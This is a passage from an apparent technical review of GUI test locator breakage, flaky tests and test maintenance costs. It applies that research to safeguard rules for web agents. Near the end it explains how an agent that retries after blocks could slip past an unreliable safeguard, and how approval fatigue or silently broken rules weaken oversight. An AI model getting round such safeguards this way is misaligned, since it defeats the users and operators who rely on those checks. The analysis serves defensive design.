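*WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) checked 780 of the tasks about a year after the dataset came out, leaving out any that mentioned particular dates, and found that 96 (12%) had expired completely. It re-recorded 542 of the others and monitored them for three months. In that time, 7 tasks expired and the recorded route changed for another 11, about 3% in total. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) drew 650 tasks at random and judged 47% to be invalid or to have an outdated route. Its definition is looser than the one in *WebCanvas*, since it includes tasks that can still be completed by another route.

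These figures are much lower than the 81.7% that Zhang and colleagues found after six months. The difference in time explains only part of the gap. Pan and colleagues used tasks of ordinary length, about eight steps on average. Their replay software also matched elements more flexibly than a single fixed locator does, and people checked the results, so a renamed id might not count as a change.

After a year, 88% of the tasks that Pan and colleagues checked had not expired, while half a year later every fixed script that Zhang and colleagues tried had failed. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the samples differ and some of the scripts may never have worked. But they are consistent with Stocco and colleagues' study, in which the 649 buttons and fields were still on the page. Websites usually keep offering a function long after a locator for it has stopped working, so an agent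 can often still use the function after a safeguard rule with a fixed locator has failed.

### Why the rates differ so much

The largest influence on these rates is the number of steps in a test. A test passes only if every step works. If each step breaks with probability *p*, and the steps break independently, then a test with *n* steps survives with probability

P(test still works) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

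In Zhang and colleagues' second run, 22 of 120 tests (18.3%) survived. If, for illustration, each test had 15 steps that failed independently, each step would have had about an 11% chance of failing over the six months. With 10 steps the figure would be 16%, and with 20 steps 8%. An 82% failure rate for whole tests is therefore compatible with a failure rate of around one in ten for single steps. The steps are not really independent, because one redesign can break several steps of the same test at once. This means more tests survive for any given step failure rate, so the true rate for a single step would be higher than these estimates.

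Zhang and colleagues deliberately pushed their rate up by choosing the longest test on each website, because they wanted to see as many kinds of failure as possible. A safeguard rule that recognizes one purchase button is more like a single step of a test, so the 82% figure would greatly exaggerate how quickly such rules stop working. A safeguard with rules for every page of a checkout is closer to a whole test, if all of the rules have to work.

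*WebTestPilot* includes a small experiment that tried 40 individual actions before and after interface changes. Some were real changes at Amazon and the US Postal Service, and the researchers made others themselves in BookStack, an open-source application. After the changes, scripts with XPath locators still found the right element in 32 cases, scripts with CSS selectors (a notation borrowed from style sheets) in 33, and Playwright scripts in 29. So 18% to 28% of the actions broke, depending on the type of script. These percentages don't show how quickly scripts break in ordinary use, because the experiment had no fixed time interval and the researchers made some of the changes to test the scripts. Forty actions are also too few to show that Playwright's locators are worse than the others.

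Several other choices raise the measured rates. Most of the open-source developers in Hammoudi's study had no interface tests of their own, so careless renaming caused them no trouble. She considered this objection and noted that Joomla still had many attribute breakages, even though its first version came with a suite of Selenium tests. It had 138, the most of any application, but it also had the most versions. Recorded locators may be more fragile than ones a careful programmer writes by hand. Stocco and colleagues attribute Collabtive's many breakages to its existing tests' heavy reliance on XPath.

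Other choices lower the figures. Stocco and colleagues counted only locator problems. Zhang and colleagues had their scripts dismiss cookie notices and wait for elements to become usable, which prevented some failures that an ordinary script would have had. They also describe no assertions in their tests, so a test that clicked the wrong elements but still reached the end could count among the 22 that passed. Excluding the 17 websites may have lowered the figures too. Those that had closed would have counted as failures, and those that block automated visitors may have locators that stop working soonest, since some websites randomize their ids to hinder data scraping.

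A breakage rate can be higher or lower depending on how far apart the versions are. For three of her applications, Hammoudi included intermediate states between releases, so each step contained fewer changes and broke fewer tests than a step between full releases would have. Zhang and colleagues' first run covered a year and a half of changes at once. Hammoudi reports rates per version rather than per month, as do Stocco and colleagues, and an application may publish two versions in a week or one in a year. Of the replay studies here that used fixed locators, only Zhang and colleagues' gives a breakage rate for a specific length of time, and its one interval with a proper baseline lasted about six months.

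## What code histories show about repairs to tests

In replay experiments, researchers choose the tests and the gap between versions. Other researchers have read the histories of software projects to find out how much attention tests get in ordinary work. Most teams keep their code in a repository managed by a version control system such as Git, which stores each saved set of changes (a commit) with its author, its date, and a diff listing the lines added and removed. A program can search thousands of commits for those that changed a test.

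Code histories cover far more projects than anyone could replay, but they record how developers changed their tests, not what happened when the tests ran. The main difficulty is telling which edits were repairs, since a developer may edit a test because a new page layout broke it, because the application has a new function, or just to tidy up.

### How often teams edit their tests

Christophe, Stevens and colleagues (2014), in *Prevalence and Maintenance of Automated Functional Tests for Web Applications*, collected 287 established Java projects that used Selenium, then looked closely at eight with at least 40 Selenium files each. In these eight, a median of four application commits passed before somebody edited a Selenium file, and three quarters of the gaps were nine commits or fewer.

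Santos de Moura and colleagues wrongly cite this result as showing that locators caused up to 75% of test files to change every nine commits. The 75% is a share of the gaps between edits, not of files, and an edit to any Selenium file ends a gap, whatever the reason for the edit. Individual files changed rarely. Among files that a team eventually deleted or rewrote beyond recognition, 75% had received at most three edits. A suite can still need frequent edits when each file rarely changes, because 200 files edited twice a year add up to more than one edit a day.

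The length of the gaps also depends on a team's habits. XWiki Enterprise averaged about 5 application commits between test edits, and the translation software Zanata averaged about 66. A Zanata developer explained that the team updated its tests for each release, not with each new feature, so the long gap doesn't show that Zanata's interface was more stable.

Di Meglio, Starace and colleagues (2026) repeated part of this work on a larger scale in *Investigating the Adoption and Maintenance of Web GUI Testing*. They selected 5,563 web applications from GitHub, each with at least 2,000 commits, 10 contributors and 100 stars. Only 472 of these (8.5%) had scripted interface tests in May 2024, with 43,670 tests in total. Santos de Moura's group later took its projects from this collection.

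The median test file lasted 372 days and received three edits. The means were 673 days and 5.8 edits. Both work out to roughly one edit every four months. Di Meglio and colleagues conclude that interface tests are more durable than their reputation suggests. That may be true, but files can also go unedited because nobody runs them any more. Di Meglio and colleagues also mention neglect as an explanation, and describe a burst of test writing at the start followed by a decline. An edit every four months also doesn't clearly conflict with the replays on live websites, where most of the long tests broke within six months.

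They also checked whether test edits follow changes to the application. For each commit that changed the application but no test, they looked for a test edit among the next *n* commits, and compared the result with how common test edits were overall:

lift = P(test edit within *n* commits of an application change) / P(test edit)

A lift of 1 would mean no connection. The average lift rose from 1.27 for one commit to 4.05 for ten, which the researchers interpret as a strong association. However, the published averages imply that the denominator stayed at about 6 or 7%, the chance that any single commit edits a test. Ten commits offer more chances for a test edit than one, so the lift would rise with the number of commits even if test edits had nothing to do with the application. The figure for one commit is the fairest, and it suggests only a weak link.

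For *n* = 0, meaning the same commit, no project showed a connection. This follows from the definitions Di Meglio and colleagues used, because they counted a commit as an application commit only if it touched no interface test. If a developer renames a button and corrects the test in the same commit, which is good practice, the comparison leaves that commit out. The result therefore doesn't confirm, as they take it to, that developers rarely change the application and its tests together.

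### What the edits were for

*Scripted GUI Testing of Android Open-Source Apps* (Coppola, Morisio and colleagues, 2019) looked at the content of the edits, using data from late 2016 on apps with tests written in frameworks such as Espresso, part of Android's official testing tools. On average, 3.8% of the individual tests and 15.4% of the test classes (the files that group tests together) changed from one release to the next.

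One of the researchers then read 1,724 diffs and looked for the reason behind each change. About 60% of the diffs contained a change linked to the app, and slightly over half of those, or roughly a third of all the diffs, involved its interface. Changes that concerned only the test's own code, such as reorganized functions or new comments, appeared in 46% of the diffs. Some diffs contained both kinds.

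For real interface tests, the share of diffs with an interface-related cause is probably higher than a third. Coppola and colleagues checked 100 of the classes that their search had identified as tests, and only 63 were tests that used the interface. For Espresso, which is mostly used to test the interface, the share was about half.

Some of these causes were tiny. In one app, the message "No Account has been added yet" lost the capital letter in "Account", and the test had to change. In another, an id changed from `morse_input_text_card` to `morse_input_text_container`.

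But an edited id doesn't prove that a test failed. Android developers usually keep tests in the same project as the app, and Coppola and colleagues note that the developers' programming tools can then rename an id in both places automatically. In that case, the history shows a changed locator even though no test broke. The tools would not update a safeguard that an outsider keeps elsewhere. Web teams have a similar advantage. In the projects that Di Meglio and colleagues studied, a median of four people maintained the interface tests, and every test maintainer also worked on the application.

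The part of a test that causes the most work seems to differ between code histories and replay experiments. In Hammoudi's replays, locators accounted for 73.6% of breakages and outdated assertions for 1.9%. But in the 83 Selenium projects where Di Meglio and colleagues counted edits by type, developers added or deleted an average of 466 assertions per project and only 105 statements with selectors. Christophe and colleagues also found that assertions, along with constants such as fixed texts and ids, changed most often.

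The disagreement is mostly about what counts as a repair. A developer who adds an assertion is usually extending a test, not repairing it. In one of the projects from 2014, the team kept updating genome strings in the assertions, so those edits reflected new data. Constants can also be part of a locator, so changing one may repair the locator. Many teams describe each page in one file that their tests share, called a page object. Correcting one locator there can repair dozens of tests, while each test still has its own assertions. Counts of edited statements are therefore a poor measure of how often locators break.

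Code histories also provide little evidence about which locators are best. Di Meglio and colleagues found that developers deleted ids more often than any other selector, and suggest that testers replaced them with XPath or CSS selectors. But developers also deleted more XPath and CSS selectors than they added, so the counts don't clearly show this switch. Some edits come from a change of tools. In 97 of the 472 projects, the team switched or added a testing framework at least once, which can mean rewriting locators that worked.

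### Putting the old locator back

Santos de Moura and colleagues found a direct way to separate repairs from other edits. They first searched 359 projects that used Cypress, Playwright or both for commits that replaced one locator with another. They found 9,572 such replacements in 211 projects. The other 148 had none, possibly because their interfaces were stable, they had very few tests, or nobody maintained the tests.

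For a sample of these changes, they rebuilt the application as it stood after the commit and ran the test twice:

1. They ran it with the new locator, and continued only if it passed.
2. They put the old locator back, left everything else as it was, and ran the test again.

If the second run failed, the old locator no longer worked on the new version, and they counted a real break. If it passed, the developer had changed a locator that would still have worked. One of their examples comes from a component for displaying tables:

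```js
cy.get('.slick-header-menu')                            // old
cy.get('.slick-header-menu .slick-menu-command-list')   // new
```

The test fails with the old locator, but that locator must still have matched an element, because the new one searches inside the element that the old one matches. This break was therefore a mis-selection that made the test fail.

The method takes a lot of manual work, since each old version needs its own database and other software to run. Santos de Moura and colleagues tried the ten projects with the most locator changes and got four working. In those four, they could validate fewer than half of the changes.

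| Project | Locator changes | Validated | Real breaks | Old locator still passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angular-Slickgrid (data tables) | 344 | 270 | 258 | 12 |
| Open MCT (NASA mission control) | 271 | 88 | 48 | 40 |
| Koenig (text editor) | 264 | 155 | 93 | 62 |
| Playwright (the framework's own code) | 399 | 67 | 50 | 17 |
| Total | 1,278 | 580 | 449 | 131 |

Of the 449 validated changes, 77% repaired real breaks. Angular-Slickgrid supplied 258 of them, and without it the share falls to 62%. The shares for individual projects range from 55% to 96%. The 77% can't be assumed to hold for all 9,572 changes, because the four projects were among those with the most locator changes and differ so much from each other. None of them is a shop or a booking site, where an agent would be likely to encounter a purchase button. Still, more than half of the validated changes in each project were repairs,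 so locator edits in busy test suites are not mainly tidying.

The classification can be wrong for two reasons. Santos de Moura and colleagues describe a single run with each locator, so a flaky test that failed on the second run would count as a break. Their search also matched old and new locators by their position in the diff. If a tester had deliberately pointed a line at a different control, the old locator might fail even though no interface change had broken it.

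The opposite error matters more for safeguards. A test can pass even though its old locator has picked the wrong element, as with AddressBook's nickname field. The method would count any such silent breakage among the 131 locators recorded as still working, and nobody has checked how many there are.

### Breakages that leave no commit

A team that gives up on a broken test may stop running it but leave the file in the repository. The file then gets no more edits and looks like a test that never needed any. Other teams delete their tests. The developers of one of the eight projects from 2014, a portal for sharing brain recordings, removed all of its Selenium tests as obsolete a few months after Christophe and colleagues collected their data.

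Later studies would largely have missed such a project. Di Meglio and colleagues acknowledge that they may have left out applications that had dropped interface testing before May 2024. Santos de Moura and colleagues searched the history of only those test files that still existed in the latest version. If teams tend to delete the tests that break most often, both studies underestimate how much trouble interface tests cause. The lifespans from 2014 overstate the trouble, because Christophe and colleagues left out files that were still in use, about 80% of the total. When they included those files, however, the number of edits per file stayed the same.

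The date of a repair doesn't show when the test broke. If a team updates its tests only before a release, as Zanata's did, a locator may have been broken for weeks before anybody fixed it. Commit histories can therefore show roughly how many repairs a test needs, but not how long it stayed broken. For a safeguard, how long it stays broken may matter more, since a broken approval rule gives no protection until somebody repairs it.

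Developers also repair only what they know is broken, and they usually find out because a test fails. If a test breaks without failing, they have no reason to edit it, so the code history shows no repair. Most broken approval rules would also go unedited, because they raise no error either. The file of a broken rule would show few edits, like that of a working rule or a well-built test on a stable page, so the only way to tell whether a rule still works is to run it against the current page.

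## Flaky tests and what teams do with alarms that are often false

A failed test should prompt someone to look for a fault in the application or the script. A flaky test can fail and then pass on the next run with the same code, so the search often finds nothing. After enough of these false alarms, people may stop looking and miss real faults.

### How the same script can pass and fail

Zhang and colleagues give an example from the travel site Agoda, where a script enters the ages of two children:

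```python
driver.find_element(By.ID, "age-dropdown-1").click()  # open child 1's list
driver.find_element(By.ID, "5-years-old").click()     # choose 5
driver.find_element(By.ID, "age-dropdown-2").click()  # open child 2's list
driver.find_element(By.ID, "7-years-old").click()     # choose 7
```

Each child's list has its own "7 years old" option, and the last locator matches both. On a bad run, this happens:

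1. The script chooses 5 for the first child, and the site begins to remove that child's list from the page.
2. The script opens the second child's list. For a moment, the DOM contains both lists.
3. The script looks for "7 years old" and gets the option in the first child's list.
4. The site finishes removing the first list.
5. The script clicks the option it found, which no longer exists, and Selenium reports a "stale element".

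If the site removes the first list slightly sooner, the script finds the right option and the test passes. The usual remedy is an explicit wait, which pauses the script until an element is ready. Zhang and colleagues say the problem can persist even then, which makes sense because the wrong option is on the page and ready when the script searches. Step 3 is a mis-selection that lasts only a moment. If the click came before the list disappeared, it might even change the first child's age to 7 without an error.

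Animations cause similar trouble. In the Firefox test described earlier, the script waited until the button existed, but *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in Swift* explains that the menu around the button could still be sliding into place when the script tapped it.

*An Empirical Analysis of UI-based Flaky Tests* (Romano, Song and colleagues, 2021) collected many more cases. One script waited for a button to appear, then clicked it while the grey shade behind a dialog box still covered it. Another test compared screenshots of a page whose avatar image came from an outside server, and failed when the server was slow. In a third project, requests from one test were still running when the next test began. A test of the mobile browser FirefoxLite tapped a shortcut to open a website, but the phone registered a long press and opened a "Remove" menu instead.

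Their sample has 235 flaky interface tests, 152 from web projects and 83 from Android projects.

| Cause | Web (152) | Android (83) | All (235) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script did not wait properly for loading, rendering or animation | 79 (52.0%) | 27 (32.5%) | 106 (45.1%) |
| Differences between platforms or screen layouts | 25 (16.4%) | 19 (22.9%) | 44 (18.7%) |
| Trouble with the testing framework, including locators | 23 (15.1%) | 17 (20.5%) | 40 (17.0%) |
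| Faulty logic in the test, such as data left over from another test | 25 (16.4%) | 20 (24.1%) | 45 (19.1%) |

Only 16 of the 235 tests (7%) were flaky because of a problem selecting elements, while locators accounted for almost three quarters of breakages in Hammoudi's replays. Flakiness and breakage therefore seem to have mostly different causes, and sturdier locators would not fix most flaky tests.

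Romano and colleagues found their web cases by searching 2.6 million commits for messages with words such as "flaky" and "intermittent", and their Android cases in closed issue reports. They therefore saw only flakiness that developers had noticed, named and dealt with in some way. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* examined 86 flaky Cypress and Playwright tests from 26 projects. Unstable networks or outside services were the most common identifiable cause, at 27% of the tests, whereas loading over the network accounted for only 8% of the older sample. One possible reason is that developers can fix a missing wait in a commit, which a search can then find, but can't fix an outside service. Also, only 36 of the 86 tests in the newer study had a cause that could be identified from the code and the log, and a network error probably leaves a clearer message there than a badly timed click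 does.

### Google's figures

The best-known figures on flakiness come from a Google engineer's blog post, *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016). About 1.5% of all test runs gave a flaky result, and almost 16% of tests had some flakiness. About 84% of changes from passing to failing involved a flaky test. These figures are ten years old and cover all kinds of tests, not just interface tests. Researchers still cite them, but not always correctly. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026), for example, applies the 1.5% to tests instead of runs.

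It may seem odd that 1.5% of runs could lead to 84% of new failures. The explanation is that real faults are rarer still. If *f* is the share of runs that fail for no reason and *r* the share that fail because of a real fault, then

share of failures that are false = *f* / (*f* + *r*)

If *f* is 1.5% and *r* is, for illustration, 0.3%, the result is 83%. Micco's 84% is not quite the share of false alarms, because a flaky test can also fail because of a real bug.

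Micco adds that an average Google project had about 1,000 tests, all of which had to pass before a release. At a false-failure rate of 1.5%, about 15 of them would fail each time. If they failed independently, all 1,000 would pass less than once in three million attempts. But flaky tests often fail together. In *Systemic Flakiness*, Parry and Hilton (2025) analysed 810 flaky tests and found that 75% belonged to clusters with shared failures, averaging 13.5 tests per cluster. Clean runs are therefore more common than the calculation suggests, and fixing one slow server may stop a dozen false alarms.

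A year after Micco's post, *Where do our flaky tests come from?* (Listfield, 2017) reported that about 63,000 of Google's 4.2 million tests had a flaky run in a given week. That is less than 2%, far below Micco's 16%, but Micco doesn't say what period the 16% covers, and more tests will flake at least once over a longer period. The share of tests that were flaky rose steeply with size, from 0.5% of those engineers had labelled small to 1.6% of medium tests and 14% of large ones.

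Listfield also examined whether Selenium's WebDriver deserved its reputation for flakiness. WebDriver tests were far flakier than average, but they were also larger. So Listfield fitted straight lines to estimate the flakiness of tests of equal size, measuring size once by memory use and once by the size of the test's program file.

| Tests | Actually flaky | Predicted for high memory use | Predicted for a large program file |
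|---|---|---|---|
| All tests | 1.65% | 9.2% | 9.0% |
| WebDriver in Java | 10.45% | 11% | 21% |
| WebDriver in Python | 18.72% | 6.8% | 17% |

High and large here mean the 95th percentile. Judged by memory use, WebDriver tests are about as flaky as other tests of their size, and Listfield concludes that the tool contributes only a little. The last column is weaker support for this conclusion, because WebDriver tests with large program files are still about twice as flaky as the rest. The fitted lines are also rough, and some predict negative flakiness for small tests. Size explains much of WebDriver's reputation for flakiness, but probably not all of it. This finding doesn't help a team that needs end-to-end tests, which are large because they start a browser and a whole application.

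More recent figures come from Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome. In *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures*, Haben, Habchi and colleagues (2023) examined 10,000 consecutive builds (versions of the program put together for testing) from a nine-month period in 2022. Every build had at least one flaky test, and the average was 178. About 11% of roughly 210,000 tests flaked at least once during the period.

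Flaky tests also take up working time. *Cross-Project Flakiness* cites an industrial study in which dealing with them took at least 2.5% of developers' productive time, while the cost of rerunning tests was negligible by comparison. Parry and Hilton cite 1.28% for repairs alone.

### Reruns

Developers most often respond to a suspicious failure by running the test again. In *Surveying the Developer Experience of Flaky Tests*, Parry, Kapfhammer and colleagues (2022) asked developers how often they responded to flaky tests in various ways, on a scale from 0 (never) to 3 (often). Rerunning the test averaged 2.67, attempting a repair 2.41, deleting the test 0.94, and moving it to a separate suite 0.77.

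Many companies rerun tests automatically. At Google, developers could mark a test as flaky, and the system then reported a failure only after three in a row. Chromium's system reruns a failed test up to five times and lets the build pass if any rerun succeeds. If a test fails with probability *q* on each run, and the runs are independent, then the chance that the system reports a failure after *k* runs is

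P(report) = *q*ᵏ

A test that fails for no reason on one run in ten will do so three times in a row only once in a thousand. A fault that is always present makes the test fail on every run, so reruns never hide it, but they delay the report. In Micco's example, a 15-minute test takes 45 minutes to report a real breakage.

Reruns hide intermittent faults. If a bug in the application makes a test fail half the time, and the system reports a failure only when every run fails, it reports the bug once in 8 attempts with three runs and once in 64 with Chromium's six. Such bugs still affect users. In *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (2021), one practitioner described intermittent test failures caused by memory problems in the product. Asked how the team had detected them, the practitioner said they had appeared at the customer's premises.

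### Quarantine, deletion and repair

A team can also quarantine flaky tests by moving them into a separate suite whose failures don't block a release. Google had a tool that automatically quarantined a test when it became too flaky and filed a bug report for developers to fix it. Ziftci and Cavalcanti point out in *De-Flake Your Tests* that a quarantined test may start to fail every time because of a real fault, and that nobody may notice among the other failures.

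In 2,415 of the 10,000 Chromium builds, at least one test failed on every rerun, which Haben and colleagues treat as a sign of a real fault. In 1,766 of those builds (73%), every such test had also flaked in some other build. A team that ignored all tests with a record of flaking would have received no alarm in those 1,766 builds.

This is close to a worst case, because it assumes that teams ignore any test that flaked even once in nine months, and some of those tests may have flaked only later. Nobody checked by hand that the failures were real. Haben and colleagues also mention a less drastic approach at Apple, where engineers ranked tests by flakiness and reduced flakiness by 44% while losing less than 1% of fault detection.

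Haben and colleagues then trained a model to recognize flaky failures from the words in a test's code. When it labelled a failure as flaky, it was right 99.2% of the time, but it also gave that label to 1,768 of 2,320 real failures (76.2%). Flaky failures outnumbered real ones by more than 90 to 1, and with a ratio like that, a filter can be right about nearly every failure it dismisses and still dismiss most of the real ones. A program that called every failure flaky would have been right 98.9% of the time and found no faults.

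Deleting a flaky test stops its false alarms, but also loses whatever the test could have caught. In 73 of the 235 cases that Romano and colleagues examined (31%), developers deleted the test, skipped it, or marked it as flaky so that its failures no longer counted. In most other cases, they changed the test's logic or how it waited. Some of these repairs only made failures rarer. For instance, developers of the web framework Next.js lengthened a pause from 3 to 10 seconds, but the test can still fail when a slow machine needs more time.

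A repair can also remove the flakiness by weakening the test. *FlakyGuard* (Li, Behrang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at Uber that sometimes finished before the program had made a call it was meant to check. A language model that saw only the test's code suggested letting the test pass whether or not the call happened. That stopped the false alarms, but the test could no longer detect a missing call. Running the new version many times would not reveal the problem, because a test that checks less passes more reliably.

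FlakyGuard gives the model the relevant parts of the program as well, and in this case it made the test wait for the call. Over six months at Uber, it produced fixes for 47.6% of the flaky tests whose failures it could reproduce, and developers accepted 51.8% of those fixes, so about a quarter of these tests got an accepted repair. The tests were for Uber's Go code, so the results may not carry over to browser tests.

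Firefox's developers have an easy way to track test failures that they don't fix at once. According to Mozilla's *Debugging Intermittent Test Failures*, somebody files a bug report when a test starts failing intermittently, and weekly counts of later failures of the same kind appear in the report, such as 5 failures in 2,740 pushes (sets of changes that developers submitted). Developers can then notice a jump from 5 to 50 without investigating each failure.

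### Whether people ignore real failures

Developers widely expect flaky tests to erode trust. In *Understanding Flaky Tests* (2019), 88 developers (73%) said that a test is no longer fully reliable once it becomes flaky. *A Survey on How Test Flakiness Affects Developers* (Gruber and Fraser, 2022) covered 335 professionals, who worried less about the computing cost of reruns than about losing trust in test results. These answers don't show whether developers ignore test failures, since people can distrust an alarm but still check it.

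Parry and colleagues asked people to rate the statement that flaky tests make them more likely to ignore failures that could be genuine, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). Those who saw flaky tests at least monthly averaged 2.32, and the others 1.96. This was the largest difference between the groups among the eight effects in the survey. Respondents who saw flaky tests often were also more likely to say they took no action about a flaky test, and less likely to say they tried to repair one. These results fit the idea that repeated false alarms make people give up, but the influence could also run the other way, since teams that neglect flaky tests will see more of them.

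Micco writes that ignoring legitimate failures in flaky tests was quite common at Google, and that developers sometimes dismissed a failure as flaky and only later realized that their code had caused it. A practitioner in *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* described people ignoring a result as "just a flake" when the product had a real problem. Neither source gives a rate. When a reader asked in the comments on the blog post how many flaky tests were due to real problems, the reply was that Google kept no accurate count of flaky tests that were masking bugs.

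Ziftci and Cavalcanti recorded how developers responded to their tool, which located the likely cause of a flaky test and showed a notice to developers whose code changes involved that test. The tool displayed 8,182 notices, and developers viewed them 501 times, or about 6%. Many of the notices may have concerned tests that the developer had no duty to fix. But they were not false alarms, so the result shows that engineers do not always read a warning even when it is correct.

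*The impact of failing, flaky, and high failure tests* compared crash reports for Firefox builds with different test results. Builds that passed all their tests had a median of 2 crash reports, while those with flaky tests had a median of 514 among beta versions and 234 among production versions. This doesn't show that ignored failures caused the crashes. A build that more people use will collect more crash reports, and a build with many risky changes may have both more test failures and more crashes.

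Taken together, this is good evidence that developers sometimes ignore real failures after many false ones, and weak evidence about how often.

### Safeguards that stop an agent too often

A safeguard can produce false alarms for the same reasons as a test. Suppose a safeguard allows clicks only on a list of permitted controls, which includes the "Apply voucher" button, and it checks the list while the page is replacing that button with a new copy. The locator finds nothing, so the safeguard blocks a harmless click that it would have allowed a second later. The arithmetic behind Google's 84% also applies. If one action in a thousand is dangerous and the safeguard wrongly stops one harmless action in a hundred, about ten of every eleven stops will be false, even if it catches every dangerous action.

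People could then respond much as software teams do. An administrator might switch off the rule that causes the most complaints, as a team might quarantine a flaky test, or a user might approve requests without reading them. This is an inference from how developers treat test failures, since none of the studies above observed people approving an agent's actions. The problem could be worse with approvals, because a developer who doubts a failure can easily rerun the test, while a user who wrongly approves a purchase may not be able to undo it. Approval rules also apply to many purchases that the user does want. Users would therefore approve nearly every request, and the habit of approving could form even if the rule never raised a false alarm.

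Automatic retries work fairly well for tests but would be dangerous in an agent safeguard. Accepting a test after any passing run treats passes as more trustworthy than failures. If a safeguard misses a forbidden click 10% of the time, independently on each attempt, an agent that tries five times has about a 41% chance of getting through (1 − 0.9⁵). An agent that retries after every block could do this without intending to get around the rule.

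Mozilla's weekly counts would be easier to adopt. If an agent's operator counted how often each rule stopped the agent, a sudden rise would suggest that the rule had begun to block harmless actions. For an approval rule, a sudden fall to zero could mean that the rule had broken and no longer triggered requests for approval.

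## What companies have spent on keeping interface tests working

Code histories don't show how long a repair takes, because an hour spent finding out why a script stopped may end in a one-line commit. To measure the effort, researchers have to interview the people who make the repairs, or work beside them and record the time. They have done this at only a handful of companies.

### Siemens and Saab

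Alégroth, Feldt and Kolström (2016), in *Maintenance of Automated Test Suites in Industry*, studied two companies that used image-recognition tests, which find a button by searching the screen for a stored picture of it. The picture serves as a locator, but it stops matching when the button's appearance changes rather than when its id changes.

At Siemens Medical, a group of 15 developers and testers had turned about 100 of its 500 manual tests into scripts over roughly four months. The researchers interviewed three of the testers seven months after the group introduced the tool. One said upkeep could take up to 60% of the time spent on these tests each week, including the time to run them. The paper's conclusion changes this to "upwards of 60 percent", but the figure is one tester's upper estimate, not a measured average. Two of the three considered the upkeep feasible and one did not, but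 all three would have recommended the tool to other teams.

The researchers measured repairs at Saab on 31 test scripts for an air-traffic management system, averaging 306 lines each. Saab had used the scripts so rarely since an earlier study that they no longer ran on the current version. One researcher and one Saab expert spent two weeks (80 working hours) on 22 scripts: 15 tests chosen as representative, one new test, and six support scripts for tasks such as starting simulators. They first updated the scripts from version 1.0 of the system to version 2.0, a large repair after long neglect. They then adapted them to a similar system for another airport, which stood in for the small repairs of a team that keeps its tests up to date.

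| | Writing | Large repair | Small repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average per script | 252 min | 113 min | 25 min |
| All 22 scripts | 92 hours | 41.5 hours | 9 hours |
| Share of writing time | | 45% | 10% |

These figures follow from the published times for each script. The paper itself gives the averages as 110 and 23 minutes, and the shares as 61.5% and 17.5%. Its shares seem to be averages of the individual scripts' ratios, so a script that took 20 minutes to write counts as much as one that took almost 12 hours. Four scripts took longer to repair than to write. The worst took 145 minutes to write and 315 to repair.

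The repair times include running each script to check it, but the writing times do not, so the shares are somewhat too high. But two people worked together on every repair, so the labour was about twice the time shown.

The researchers also tested whether they could have predicted the repair effort. Before the repairs, one of them compared the old and new written test instructions and scored each script from 1 to 10 for expected work. The scores barely correlated with the actual repair times (0.17 for the large repair and 0.07 for the small one), so a list of known changes would have been a poor basis for a budget.

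### Frequent small repairs and rare large ones

The small repair took about a fifth as long as the large one. In the large repair, the pair had to change both the pictures and the sequence of steps, at an average of 47 and 66 minutes per script. In the small repair, they mostly replaced pictures, which was easier. Alégroth and colleagues conclude that frequent maintenance costs less than rare, large repairs.

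The difference is plausible, but the comparison probably exaggerates it. The same two people did the small repair just after the large one, when they knew the scripts well. During the large repair, they had also moved all the image references into one shared file, which would have made any later repair easier. And a team that makes small repairs makes more of them, so less work per repair doesn't guarantee less work in total.

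Frequent repair has another advantage that these hours leave out. Like a broken approval rule, Saab's neglected scripts did nothing useful until somebody repaired them.

The study identifies 13 factors that affect how long a repair takes:

| Effect on one repair | Factors |
|---|---|
| Adds a few minutes at most | Number of images; tester's knowledge and experience |
| Adds up to an hour | Tester's ability to think in sequences and timing; variable names and script logic; difference between the old and new versions; support scripts |
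| Adds more than an hour | Length of the test; loops and branches; simulators |
| Can prevent the repair | Functions missing from the application; simulators that no longer work with it; defects in the application; limits of the testing tool |

A defect can prevent a repair by stopping the script before the steps the tester needs to check. The researchers based the ratings on their own judgement of the repairs, the interviews and earlier literature, and did not measure each factor separately. The low rating for experience is especially uncertain because experts did all the repairs at Saab. Siemens had tried letting nurses write tests, but decided that teaching them would cost more than it was worth.

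A safeguard rule that recognizes one button is very short and has no loops or simulators, so most of the factors that make interface tests expensive to maintain wouldn't apply to it.

### When automation pays back

Alégroth and colleagues also estimate when automated tests become cheaper than manual ones. If *W* is the number of hours needed to write the tests, *M* the weekly hours of manual testing they replace, and *R* the weekly hours of repair, then

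weeks until payback = *W* / (*M* − *R*)

Saab had 70 manual tests for the system. At 252 minutes each, writing scripts for all of them would take 294 hours. Saab's staff said that at most two scripts would need repair in a week, so with frequent maintenance *R* is 2 × 23 = 46 minutes, or 0.77 hours. The paper doesn't print *M*, but a value of 2.48 hours a week comes close to all three of its published results:

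294 / (2.48 − 0.77) ≈ 172 weeks

The published figure is 180 weeks, about three and a half years.

If Saab instead repaired all 70 scripts at once every 60 weeks, each round would take 70 × 110 minutes, or 128 hours. That averages 2.14 hours a week, almost as much as manual testing takes. After eight rounds, the total time would be 294 + 8 × 128 hours, or about 1,320 hours. Manual testing would reach the same total in week 532, which matches the published result of about ten years.

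The third result is for an imaginary project that spends 20% of its time on testing, compared with 7% at Saab. *M* then rises to about 7.1 hours, and the tests break even after about 47 weeks (45 in the paper). This comparison favors automation, because the 20% includes tests of small pieces of code, which interface tests would not replace.

The break-even date is very sensitive to the inputs. With large repairs, lowering *M* from 2.48 to 2.40 hours delays it from week 532 to week 657. With frequent repairs, fixing seven broken scripts a week instead of two would take more time than the manual testing, so automation would never break even. Saab's staff chose two as an upper limit because their system changed slowly, but many websites change faster.

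The model counts only costs. Automated tests can run every night, and the work at Saab uncovered eight defects, so a company may reasonably keep tests that never save it any hours. The case for keeping a safeguard is even stronger, because its benefit is the harm it prevents. *Estimating Return on Investment for GUI Test Automation Frameworks* (Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues, 2019) studied a different industrial system and estimated upkeep from the history of code changes. It also found that writing the tests was the leading cost of introducing them.

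### Why Spotify gave up image recognition

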